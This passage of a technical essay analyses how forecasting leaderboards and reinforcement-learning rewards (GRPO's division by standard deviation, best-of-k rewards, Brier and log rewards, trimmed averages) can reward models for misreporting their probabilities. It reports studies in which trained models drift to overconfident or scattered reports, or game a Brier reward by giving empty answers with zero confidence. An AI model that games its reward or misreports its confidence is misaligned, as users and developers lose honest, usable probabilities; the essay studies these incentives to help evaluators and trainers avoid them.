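Metaculus surveyed the makers of bots in its spring 2026 tournament about their methods. *What AI forecasting strategy works best* reports that bots whose code extremised their forecasts tended to have lower average scores, but the correlation (−0.30 across 41 bots) wasn't significant after allowing for the 33 features tested. Theory predicts a lower average for bots that exaggerate, but the survey didn't examine whether extremising improved a bot's chance of coming first, or whether any bot bet on a shared event.

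An evaluator could test for this directly and fairly easily by asking a model for the probability that party A wins, the probability of some later event if A wins, the probability of that event if A loses, and the event's overall probability. If the model answers 50%, 90% and 10% to the first three, its overall answer should be 50%. An overall answer near 90% would mean that the model was treating A's victory as a fact. The evaluator wouldn't have to wait for the election to run this test.

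### More events and more entrants

The number of separate events behind the questions matters more than the number of questions. Suppose a leaderboard has equally many questions about each of several unrelated events, and each event has a 50% chance of happening. For each event, a gambler picks a side at random. A bold gambler reports 100% for its side, and a mild one reports 60%. The table shows the chance that at least one gambler beats all the honest models.

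| Separate events | 1 bold gambler | 100 bold gamblers | 1 mild gambler | 100 mild gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | almost 100% | 50% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 5% | 99.6% | 38% | almost 100% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 14% | almost 100% |
| 400 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 2% | 87% |
| 1,600 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.003% | 0.3% |

With more events, bold gamblers soon stop winning, but mild exaggerators can keep winning for much longer because exaggeration worsens their Brier score by only 0.01 on average. Adding entrants makes it more likely that a gambler wins, since only one has to be lucky. These calculations are original, but *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) reports similar figures for a single rival. There, a forecaster whose probabilities are off by 10 percentage points has about a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions,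 and a 2% chance over 400.

MacKay also gives a rule for how large a lead must be to be convincing. If two forecasters' reports typically differ by δ, the difference between their average Brier scores over N independent questions has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. For reports that differ by 10 percentage points over 100 questions, that bound is 0.01, and a lead is convincing only above about 0.02. MacKay won a World Cup forecasting contest at the University of York in 2010 by 0.002, and concludes that he had probably been lucky.

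When questions are correlated, a model needs a larger lead to be convincing. As with the square root of a Brier score, 100 questions whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.1 can behave like about nine independent ones. If the forecasters' disagreements all line up with the common cause, the lead then needs to be about 0.07.

When the *models* are correlated, by contrast, choosing the best of them adds little to the winning score, because models that make nearly the same forecasts have nearly the same luck. The similar models in the World Cup studies are therefore less exposed to this problem than the same number of independent ones. But in such a field, even a slight lean in its forecasts gives a model a good chance of coming first.

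### Publishing the best of several variants

A developer can add entrants that the public never sees by testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants on the election questions. The probabilities they give party A average the honest 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. After the election, the best-scoring variant will be one that gave the winning party about 60%. It scores about 0.16, compared with 0.25 for an honest model. On questions about the next election, a model with a lean of that size would have an expected score of 0.26. The developer has unintentionally selected a model that misreports its probabilities, and its good score will look like skill at predicting elections.

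Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, has let developers test models privately in this way. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

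Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, as the organization is now called, replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy ratings still benefits. If the published margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, the higher-rated of two identical copies would be rated about 6 points too high on average, and the highest-rated of 27 just over 20 points too high.

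The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Arena objected that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. In its own analysis, it found a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, which would fade as new votes came in. Arena also argued that helping developers find their best model is good. This is a fair point about variants that really differ in quality, but not about gains that come from luck. The 38-point gap between the larger Aya models is probably partly real.

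Arena has since tightened its rules. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), published soon after the dispute, applied only when more than 10 models had been in testing at once, and marked a rating as provisional until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. Now Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* marks the score of any model that went through anonymous testing as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. Developers may still test several variants, but under the policy Arena updated in April 2026, they must confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one tested. Fresh votes remove all the luck only if the old votes no longer count. If Arena pools 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 from after it, about three fifths of the luck remains.

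Because Chatbot Arena compares models' answers rather than their stated probabilities, the dispute is evidence that selection can inflate a rating, but not that selection has led any model to misreport its probabilities.

### How much luck inflates the top score

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the top score was inflated on 14 benchmarks of coding, customer service and other tasks. They call this inflation the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. It ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven of the benchmarks.

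On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck contributed 0.9 points to that score. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

They estimate the luck by *bootstrapping*, which means simulating new tests by drawing tasks at random from the existing one. For SWE-bench Verified, the procedure is as follows:

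1. Draw 268 tasks from the 500, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on them.
2. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract the same model's score on all 500.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a smaller test is noisier than the full one.

The draws have to be smaller than the full test because of near-ties. If two models are equally good but one got lucky on the 500 tasks, draws of 500 would still tend to favor it. In smaller draws, the noise is large compared with such leads, so either model can win.

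To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the winner again on the other half. On average, the winner's score was 2.38 points too high before the correction and off by 0.73 points after it. Among closely matched models, the inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. The two largest corrections were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

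The method assumes that the tasks are independent, so it is unsuitable for the election example. If party A wins, the model that was certain of A has a perfect score on every question, and therefore on every random draw of questions. The bootstrap would estimate its luck as zero, although its score of 0 is better than its true expected score of 0.50. Xu and colleagues tried drawing whole groups of related coding tasks together, but this made little difference to their result for SWE-bench Verified. A forecasting benchmark would have to draw whole events, and there is only one to draw if a single election decides every question.

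### Testing over several periods

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* proposes testing models over several separate periods as a remedy. Each period needs its own forecast date and its own questions. If a model makes its forecasts for both 2025 and 2026 in September 2024, the same unknown election result affects both years. If it makes the 2026 forecasts in September 2025 instead, the election result is already known, so any bet has to be on another uncertain event.

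Scoring models over a few periods makes extreme exaggeration less likely to win, but not slight exaggeration. Suppose there are three periods, each with an even-odds election. A model that reports certainty has to guess all three correctly to beat a model that honestly reports 50%, so its chance falls from 50% with one election to 12.5%. A model that reports 60% only has to guess two correctly, so its chance is still 50%.

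Current benchmarks often use a single date. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) ask models to answer 287 forecasting questions as of July 1, 2026. The events have already happened, so results are available immediately, which also makes it easy for a developer to try many variants and publish the best. The researchers can generate questions for other dates, and had already produced 532 for March 1, 2026, so testing over several periods is feasible. But each date has to come after a model's training data ends, so a newly released model may have only a few months of usable events, probably too few for several periods with unrelated major events.

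*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* also notes that investors judge an investment by its risk as well as its average return. Reporting how much each model's score varies between periods would help users recognize models that gamble. Ranking models by a risk-adjusted score would be less safe, because a model that believed an event was 70% likely could reduce its risk by reporting a probability closer to 50%.

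## Rewards combined within reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses scores to change a model, whereas a leaderboard uses them to compare finished models. Before changing the model, the training algorithm combines the scores of several sampled answers, which can reward misreporting even if each answer's score is strictly proper. The best-studied case is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Developers often use it to train forecasters on Brier scores. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents this way to predict real events from day to day, and *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains an agent that researches questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

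### How GRPO turns scores into updates

For each question, a training step works as follows:

1. The model produces G answers to the same question.
2. The developer's program gives each answer a reward, with higher rewards better.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with positive results become more likely and answers with negative results less likely.

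The result of step 4 is the answer's *advantage*:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group).

Suppose a model believes there is a 70% chance that the answer is yes, its four sampled reports are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed. All four reports are scored against the same outcome. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.057 if the answer is yes and 0.168 if it is no. The table averages over the two outcomes, weighting yes by 70% and no by 30%.

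| Report | Expected result after subtracting the mean | Expected advantage after dividing as well |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% (honest) | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | −0.025 | +0.38 |

After the subtraction, 70% is still the best report. After the division, 90% is the best, and the update makes the honest report slightly less likely.

Subtracting the mean is harmless for the same reason as subtracting a reference forecast's score. The group's mean does include the report's own reward, with weight 1/G, but *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this multiplies every expected advantage by (G − 1)/G, so the order of the reports doesn't change. A related algorithm, RLOO, avoids this scaling by subtracting the mean of the other answers' rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the advantages from the two methods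 differ only by a constant factor.

Dividing by the standard deviation does harm because the standard deviation depends on the outcome. In the example, it is about three times as large after a no as after a yes, so the yes outcome gets about three times as much weight. The formula for outcome-dependent weights then gives 87% as the best report for a belief of 70%.

### The drift toward certainty

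The distortion grows as training goes on, because the weights depend on what the model currently reports. Suppose its sampled reports cluster around q, with a small standard deviation s. The spread of the rewards is then roughly s times the slope of the score at q. For the Brier score, that is 2(1 − q)s after a yes and 2qs after a no. For the log score it is s/q and s/(1 − q). In both cases the two spreads stand in the ratio

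(1 − q) : q.

The ratio is the same for any smooth strictly proper score S. A forecaster whose belief is q can't gain by moving slightly away from q, so the slopes must satisfy

q·S′(q, 1) + (1 − q)·S′(q, 0) = 0,

and this fixes their ratio. Dividing by the spreads therefore makes the weight on yes q/(1 − q) times the weight on no. For a belief of p, the odds of the best report become

p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q).

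The update treats the model's current reports as if they were a second, independent source of evidence. If the model believes 70% and honestly reports about 70%, the training target is 84.5%. Once the reports have moved there, the target is 92.7%, and so on:

| Belief | Target when reports are honest | Target once reports reach the previous one | Next target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
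| 55% | 59.9% | 64.6% | 69.1% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 92.7% | 96.7% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.98% |

Real training moves in small steps instead of jumping to each target, but in the same direction. Reports drift toward 100% when the model's belief is above 50% and toward 0 when it is below. At exactly 50%, the target equals the current reports, so training doesn't correct them if they drift.

With groups of two, the link to win rates is exact. Dividing the two rewards by their standard deviation always turns them into +1 for the better report and −1 for the worse one, so the model is trained to beat its own other sample as often as possible, regardless of the margin. Larger groups keep some information about margins within the group, but they still lose the comparison that deters exaggeration, between a small gain after a yes and a large loss after a no.

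These formulas for clustered reports are original calculations. Bereket and Leskovec worked mainly with the log score and found the same pattern of bias for the Brier score. They expected it for strictly proper scores in general but did not prove it.

They also compared the expected advantages for three sets of reports at a belief of 70%. When a model's reports are spread evenly across the whole range, yes and no outcomes produce equal spreads of scores, so the division does not shift the target. Under the formula for the Brier score, the target is about 79% when reports are scattered loosely around 70%, and about 98% when nearly all reports are above 90%. A model can therefore first learn roughly the right probability and then drift away from it.

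### Two experiments with yes-or-no outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on artificial data. They made 10,000 questions in 20 categories and gave each category a randomly chosen chance of a yes. Their "language model" only chose a probability from 1% to 99% for each category, with the log score as its reward. With the division, it learned to report 99% for every category where yes was more likely than not and 1% for every other category.

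In the second experiment, the open model Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real biological experiments. It estimated the probability that using CRISPR to reduce one gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in human cells. The table compares the two versions of GRPO. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. AUROC, as before, measures only how well the reports rank the events.

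| Task and method | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, with the division | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Artificial data, without it | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
| CRISPR, with the division | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| CRISPR, without it | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |

RLOO did about as well as GRPO with the division removed, and so did PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second model to predict the reward.

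The first row is almost exactly what a model would produce by always reporting near-certainty. If the true chances range evenly from 0 to 100%, always picking the likelier answer is correct 75% of the time, and stating 99% each time leaves a gap of 0.24 between confidence and accuracy. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem, because the drift never moves a report to the wrong side of 50%. Recalibrating the finished model couldn't fully fix it, because once categories with a 55% and a 95% chance both get a report of 99%, the reports no longer distinguish them. This also explains the lower AUROC.

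The CRISPR result probably overstates the damage a careful developer would see. The reward of the run with the division started falling early on held-out questions, but Bereket and Leskovec still evaluated it at the same late step as the other runs to see how its behavior would develop. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the best held-out reward would have had a less overconfident model, though also a less trained one.

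### Questions with several possible outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. Their method, AlphaBet, trains an agent to search the news and forecast Polymarket events at several dates before each event is settled. Their second proposition says that mean subtraction preserves the direction of the expected update, and that with large groups the division changes the target for outcome k from the belief p(k) to

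p(k)/(σₖ + ε), rescaled so that the targets add up to one.

Here σₖ is the standard deviation of the model's scores when outcome k happens, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The target equals the belief only if all the σₖ are equal.

Ye and colleagues show that the target is more extreme than the belief if likelier outcomes have smaller spreads, but otherwise it can be flatter or can shift probability between outcomes. Suppose a model believes that three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and it is scored with the Brier score. If its reports scatter evenly around that belief, the target is about 60%, 25% and 15%. If they instead scatter evenly around 20%, 40% and 40%, as they might early in training, the target is about 43%, 34% and 23%, which is flatter than the belief. With two outcomes, a model that believes one has a 70% chance but currently reports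 about 20% has a target of 37%. The flatter targets in these examples are temporary, because the targets become more extreme as the reports move.

To measure the effect in a large model, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, using either a Brier reward or a log reward. For each reward, they trained it with and without the division, then scored 3,188 forecasts from each trained model. Their Brier score sums the squared errors over all the options, so it runs from 0 to 2.

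| Reward | Division | Unusable forecasts | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 121 | 0.763 | −2.005 |
| Brier | no | 3 | 0.673 | −1.515 |
| Log | yes | 10 | 0.779 | −2.127 |
| Log | no | 13 | 0.687 | −1.542 |

The model's Brier score was 0.731 before training, and giving every option the same probability scores 0.771. Both runs with the division therefore made the model worse, to about the level of a forecaster with no information.

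Unusable forecasts get the worst possible score, and they account for roughly half of the gap in the first pair. Without them, the Brier scores would be about 0.714 and 0.672. In the second pair they make almost no difference. Ye and colleagues also compared only the forecasts that were usable in both runs of a pair, and the scores were still significantly better without the division. The division hurt scores mainly by worsening calibration, with reported probabilities that were too extreme. Differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.099 and 0.114), but p-values that low don't rule out a small effect.

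The experiment doesn't match the theory exactly, because the proposition assumes that all the samples in a group rest on the same evidence, whereas AlphaBet's samples can find different articles. The log reward was also improper, as Ye and colleagues point out, because they counted any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% to keep rewards finite. A model that gives an outcome a 0.05% chance does better by moving that probability to the other outcomes and reporting 0. This flaw affects only very small probabilities and was present in both log-reward runs, so it can't explain the gap between them.

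### Why developers divide, and who has stopped

GRPO became popular for mathematics and programming, where dividing by the standard deviation is much less harmful. A math problem has a fixed answer, and a sample earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. If a share η of the samples is correct, the standard deviation is √(η(1 − η)). Dividing by it changes how much the whole problem counts but not which answers are best. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with such rewards the standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update. Dividing by it therefore strengthens the updates from problems where the samples are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong.

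The division favors very hard and very easy problems over those in between. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which used groups of eight, the division multiplied the rewards by an average of 2.84 on the hardest problems and 2.43 on easy ones. But the effect on accuracy can be small. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with one billion parameters on school math for 80 steps. The standard version solved 52.6% of the test problems, and a version without the division solved 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs. On average, the difference between the versions was no larger than the difference between those two runs.

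That version was Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced. It drops the divisions by the standard deviation and by the length of each answer, because both bias the updates. More generally, the choice of divisor helps determine what training maximizes, even in mathematics. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that dividing the same sum of rewarded updates by the number of correct samples, instead of the number of all samples, changes the objective.

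The division is usually done for stability, since it gives every question updates of a similar size whatever the scale of its rewards. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, accepted that reason but dropped the division for forecasting. They argue that it hides an important asymmetry, in which overconfidence usually gains a little reward and occasionally loses a lot. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the range, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without it, 7.9% were. These shares alone don't prove overconfidence, since many market questions have lopsided odds. But the model also gave a probability of 1 while commenting that this was right "unless I'm missing something", so its certainty is hard to defend as honest.

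Dropping the division led to some answers that switched between English and Chinese or contained gibberish, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for both. They note that Brier scores limit the risk of instability, because no single reward can be very large. Training on about 110,000 questions without the division lowered their model's Brier score from 0.215 to 0.192 and its calibration error from 0.089 to 0.054.

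Others have since removed the division too, partly for different reasons. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), who trained OpenForecaster in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, say that removing it makes training *more* stable when rewards vary little. That is plausible, because dividing by a tiny spread magnifies trivial differences. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) removed it in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when training models to state their confidence, hoping to help with extreme miscalibration. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing it improved a measure of how faithfully a model expresses uncertainty by an average of 0.06.

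A developer who wants updates of similar size could also keep dividing, but by a number that doesn't depend on the outcome. For a probability forecast, the program can calculate what each report would have earned under either outcome, and so can calculate both spreads. In the opening example they are 0.057 and 0.168, with an average of 0.112. Dividing by 0.112 whatever the outcome would leave 70% as the best report. The experiments described here didn't test this remedy, and it wouldn't prevent the magnified noise that worried Chandak and colleagues.

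### Rewarding the best of several samples

Another way to combine rewards is to give a set of k samples the reward of its best member. This is a serious mistake for probability forecasts, because with k = 2, a model that reports 0% once and 100% once always gets a perfect best score, even though its reports carry no information about the event. This is like publishing only the best of several variants of a model, except that the selection happens at every training step.

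In practice a model usually produces its samples independently, so it can't arrange to give one of each. It can still gain by making its reports random. Let F(u) be the share of its reports below u. If the event happens, the better of two reports is the higher one, and if it doesn't, the better one is the lower. The expected Brier score of the better report is

∫₀¹ 2·[p(1 − u)·F(u)² + (1 − p)·u·(1 − F(u))²] du,

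and minimizing the expression in brackets at each u gives

F(u) = (1 − p)u / [p(1 − u) + (1 − p)u].

For a belief of 50%, F(u) is u, so the best strategy is to report a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 100%. For a belief of 70%, half the reports should be above 70% and half below it, with 30% of all reports below 50%.

| Strategy at a belief of 70% | Expected score of the better of two reports | Expected score of one report |
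|---|---|---|
| Honest 70% both times | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Best independent random reports | 0.145 | 0.29 |
| 0% once and 100% once | 0 | 0.50 |

(These are original calculations.) Someone who collected many reports could recover the model's belief from their median. But a user who saw only one report would do better with a forecaster who always says 50%, which scores 0.25. The problem gets worse with larger sets. With eight samples, a model can choose between 0% and 100% by coin flip each time, and its expected best score is 0.004 whatever it believes.

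The same idea makes sense when a program can check the answers. In *pass@k* training, the goal is for at least one of k attempts to be correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time therefore has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. A programmer can run the tests and keep an attempt that passes, so the failed attempts waste only computing time. Nobody can pick out the best of several forecasts until the event has happened, and by then the forecast is no longer useful.

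Researchers have proposed several versions of this training since 2025. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) divides a problem's samples into groups of k, gives each group one reward, and applies GRPO's subtraction and division to those rewards. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that the pass@k goal amounts to giving more weight to problems with few correct samples. Training for pass@k encourages a model to keep trying different approaches. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), it restarted learning on hard tasks where training with the ordinary reward had stalled.

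Pass@k training can also make single attempts worse. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that this training gives hard problems more weight, and that updates that help with hard problems can hurt performance on easier ones. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* suggests changing k during training, which often gave strong results on both single attempts and pass@k.

The danger for forecasting comes from versions for graded rewards, known as *max@k*. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* already covers this case, *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) uses it to prepare models for when users will keep the best of several outputs, and *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a more stable way to estimate the updates. A developer could use a Brier score as the graded reward, and the model would then learn to scatter its reported probabilities.

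When a model has sampled several answers to a question it is uncertain about, it is safer to choose between them by their stated confidence, which doesn't require knowing the outcome. Damani and colleagues had a model answer each question several times. Weighting each answer's vote by its confidence was more accurate than either a plain majority vote or taking the single most confident answer.

### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

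When a model chooses its own answer and also states a confidence, a developer has two things to reward. As described earlier, a Brier reward alone lets the model gain by giving a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence, and a point for correctness removes that incentive. Damani and colleagues worked out how large the point must be, for any proper score. Their general reward is

λ·(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − S(q, correctness),

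where q is the stated confidence and S is a proper score with lower values better. Their theorem has two parts:

1. For any given answer, the best confidence to state is the believed probability p that the answer is correct. The correctness term doesn't depend on q, so it can't affect this.
2. Among answers with honest confidence, the one most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward, provided that S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

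The condition comes from the expected reward for honesty,

V(p) = λp − p·S(p, 1) − (1 − p)·S(p, 0).

Its slope is λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0), because small changes in an honest report have no first-order effect on the expected score. The condition keeps this slope from being negative, so a likelier answer is never worth less. (The last line of the published proof omits λ, but the result is correct.)

For the Brier score, S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so λ = 1 is enough. The problem returns gradually as λ falls below 1, because V(p) = p(p − (1 − λ)) is negative for any p between 0 and 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, for example, a model scores higher by replacing any answer that is less than 50% likely to be correct with one that is certainly wrong.

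With the log score, no finite λ removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose for every p, because the penalty for assigning low confidence to a correct answer has no limit. At λ = 1, any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct has a lower expected reward than a deliberate error. At λ = 5 that threshold falls to about 2%, so in practice a large correctness reward would remove most of the incentive.

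Damani and colleagues confirmed the difference in a toy task. A model received up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one, but could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the Brier version of the reward, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and was well calibrated. With the log version, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but had zero accuracy.

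For their main test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from the training questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on those tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
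| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Brier only | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The last row matches the theory's prediction for λ = 0. When the model trained on correctness was trained further with the Brier reward alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. With the log version of the combined reward, the model did not collapse on HotpotQA and reached 59.5% accuracy, so a model may not learn to cheat even when the reward gives it an incentive to.

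The combined reward works well but has limits. Its calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large. With a newer model, Qwen3-8B, the reward reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23. On mathematics, a separate model trained to judge the answers had the same calibration error (0.10) as the model trained with the combined reward and was better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but using a separate judge means running two models.

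Chandak and colleagues found that a larger λ can help even when λ = 1 already satisfies the theorem. They trained OpenForecaster on about 50,000 open-ended questions from the news, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. Their "only Brier score" reward is the same as Damani and colleagues' combined reward with λ = 1. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding another point for correctness, which raises λ to 2, reduced this to about 4% and improved accuracy without worsening the Brier score on the validation questions.

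Under both rewards, a model does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its probability honestly, but it gains more from looking for an answer when λ = 2. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward for reporting p is p² at λ = 1 and p² + p at λ = 2. A guess with a 10% chance of being correct therefore earns 0.01 more than "Unknown" at λ = 1 and 0.11 more at λ = 2. A model learns more readily from the larger difference. For yes-or-no questions, Chandak and colleagues used the Brier score alone, which is safe there because the model reports a probability for a fixed event and does not choose an answer.

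Both research teams removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and their guarantee depends on this. If every sample in a group gives the same answer, they all receive the same score for correctness, so subtracting the mean cancels it and leaves only the differences in Brier score. Dividing those differences by their standard deviation would again push the stated confidence toward 0 or 100%, even though the reward satisfies the theorem.

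## Choosing an aggregate when scores contain outliers

Evaluators usually have good reason to use medians and trimmed means, because test results often contain a few extreme scores that have little to do with a model's quality but can decide the ranking in a plain average. It is hard to limit the influence of these scores without also discarding the large losses that deter forecasters from exaggerating their confidence.

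### How a few scores can dominate an average

The log score is the most exposed to outliers because its penalty for a wrong answer has no limit. Suppose one forecaster always reports 90% for the more likely answer and another always reports a higher probability. The table shows how many correct answers the more confident forecaster needs to make up for one miss.

| Report, against a rival at 90% | Log score | Brier score |
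|---|---|---|
| 98% | 19 | 16 |
| 99.9% | 44 | 19 |
| 99.99% | 66 | 19 |
| 100% | no number is enough | 19 |

A forecaster can incur a loss it doesn't deserve because the recorded answer is wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites an error rate of 1–5% for a system that resolved questions by automated search, and it also cites repeated cases of mistaken or controversial resolutions on Polymarket. Suppose 2% of recorded answers are wrong, and for events that are practically certain, one forecaster correctly reports 99.99% while a rival reports 90%. The first forecaster then has 49 recorded hits for every recorded miss. It needs 66 hits per miss to beat the rival under the log score, so it loses, but it wins under the Brier score, where it needs only 19.

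Wrong labels also change the best report. If a random share η of the labels is flipped, an event with probability p is recorded as a yes with probability η + (1 − 2η)p, which is the best number to report under any strictly proper score. With 5% of labels flipped, a model that believes 99% does best to report 94.1%, and one that believes 70% does best to report 68%.

*Pitfalls* proves a simpler version for the log score. Its forecaster raises every probability below t to t and lowers every probability above 1 − t to 1 − t. If the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 100%, the best t is 2η/(1 + 2η), or 9.1% when η is 5%. This lowers the average log loss (the log score with its sign reversed) from 0.550 to 0.545, and reporting the exact chance of a recorded yes would lower it to 0.543. *Pitfalls* concludes that label noise makes scoring rules not strictly proper. More precisely, they stay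 strictly proper for the recorded answer, which isn't quite the event users care about.

Averages can also mix items whose scores differ greatly in scale. King (2023), in *Choosing the right forecast*, gives the example of stock returns, which are much harder to predict in volatile periods. Under the CRPS, the score for numerical forecasts described in the section on averages, those periods can count for far more than calm ones. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) calls a score *locally scale invariant* if a small error, measured relative to the spread of the true distribution, receives the same penalty whatever the spread. Squared error does not have this property, because doubling the spread quadruples the penalty for the same relative error.

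The log score is scale invariant, but King notes that it often isn't robust to outliers. A scaled version of the CRPS is also scale invariant, and modifying it can make it robust, but then it is no longer strictly scale invariant. The inventors of these scores conjecture that no score can be both. Scale invariance isn't always desirable, though. If the items are counts of events in different countries, it gives each person in a small country more influence than each person in a large one. All these scores are proper, so choosing between them affects how models rank but not which probabilities a model should report.

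### Robust averages in reinforcement learning

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) did much to popularize the interquartile mean in AI. It studied programs that learn to play Atari games, where researchers usually rescale each game's score so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Two of the programs scored above 50 on one game, James Bond. In a set of 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds about 0.9 to a program's mean, nearly as much as improving from random play to human level on every game.

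Researchers usually dealt with outliers by taking the median over games, but a program can score zero on nearly half the games without changing the median. The median is also noisy. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100K, a set of 26 games with limited practice time, and then simulated smaller experiments by sampling from the results. Most published papers had used three to five runs, but a reliable median required 50 to 100. The interquartile mean, calculated by pooling the runs from all the games, required far fewer because it averages the middle half of the scores, whereas a median depends on the size of only one or two.

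Researchers still use it for these reasons. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses it because easy games such as Breakout, Boxing and Krull would inflate the mean. *KernelGenBench* (2026), which tests how well models write fast low-level code, also describes its advantages, but the main tables report the geometric mean because the scores are ratios of speeds.

The interquartile mean can hide failures as well as lucky successes. In *SUN* (2026), which studies agents that explore mazes, one version of the method ranked second by interquartile mean but fifth by median. It had collapsed in some runs on the two hardest mazes, and the trimming removed those runs. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that on Atari, nearly all of a game's five runs often land in the same quarter of the scores, so the trimming drops entire games,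 not just odd runs. A developer then has little reason to improve a program on its worst games.

That is a real drawback, but it doesn't encourage misreporting, since an Atari program states no probabilities. The outliers that worried Agarwal and colleagues were mostly very good scores on easy games, and dropping those removes no penalty. On a forecasting test, the extreme scores mostly come from giving a high probability to something that turns out to be wrong. Dropping them removes the penalty for overconfidence, so a model that believes 70% does best by reporting 90%.

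### Two recent uses of the median

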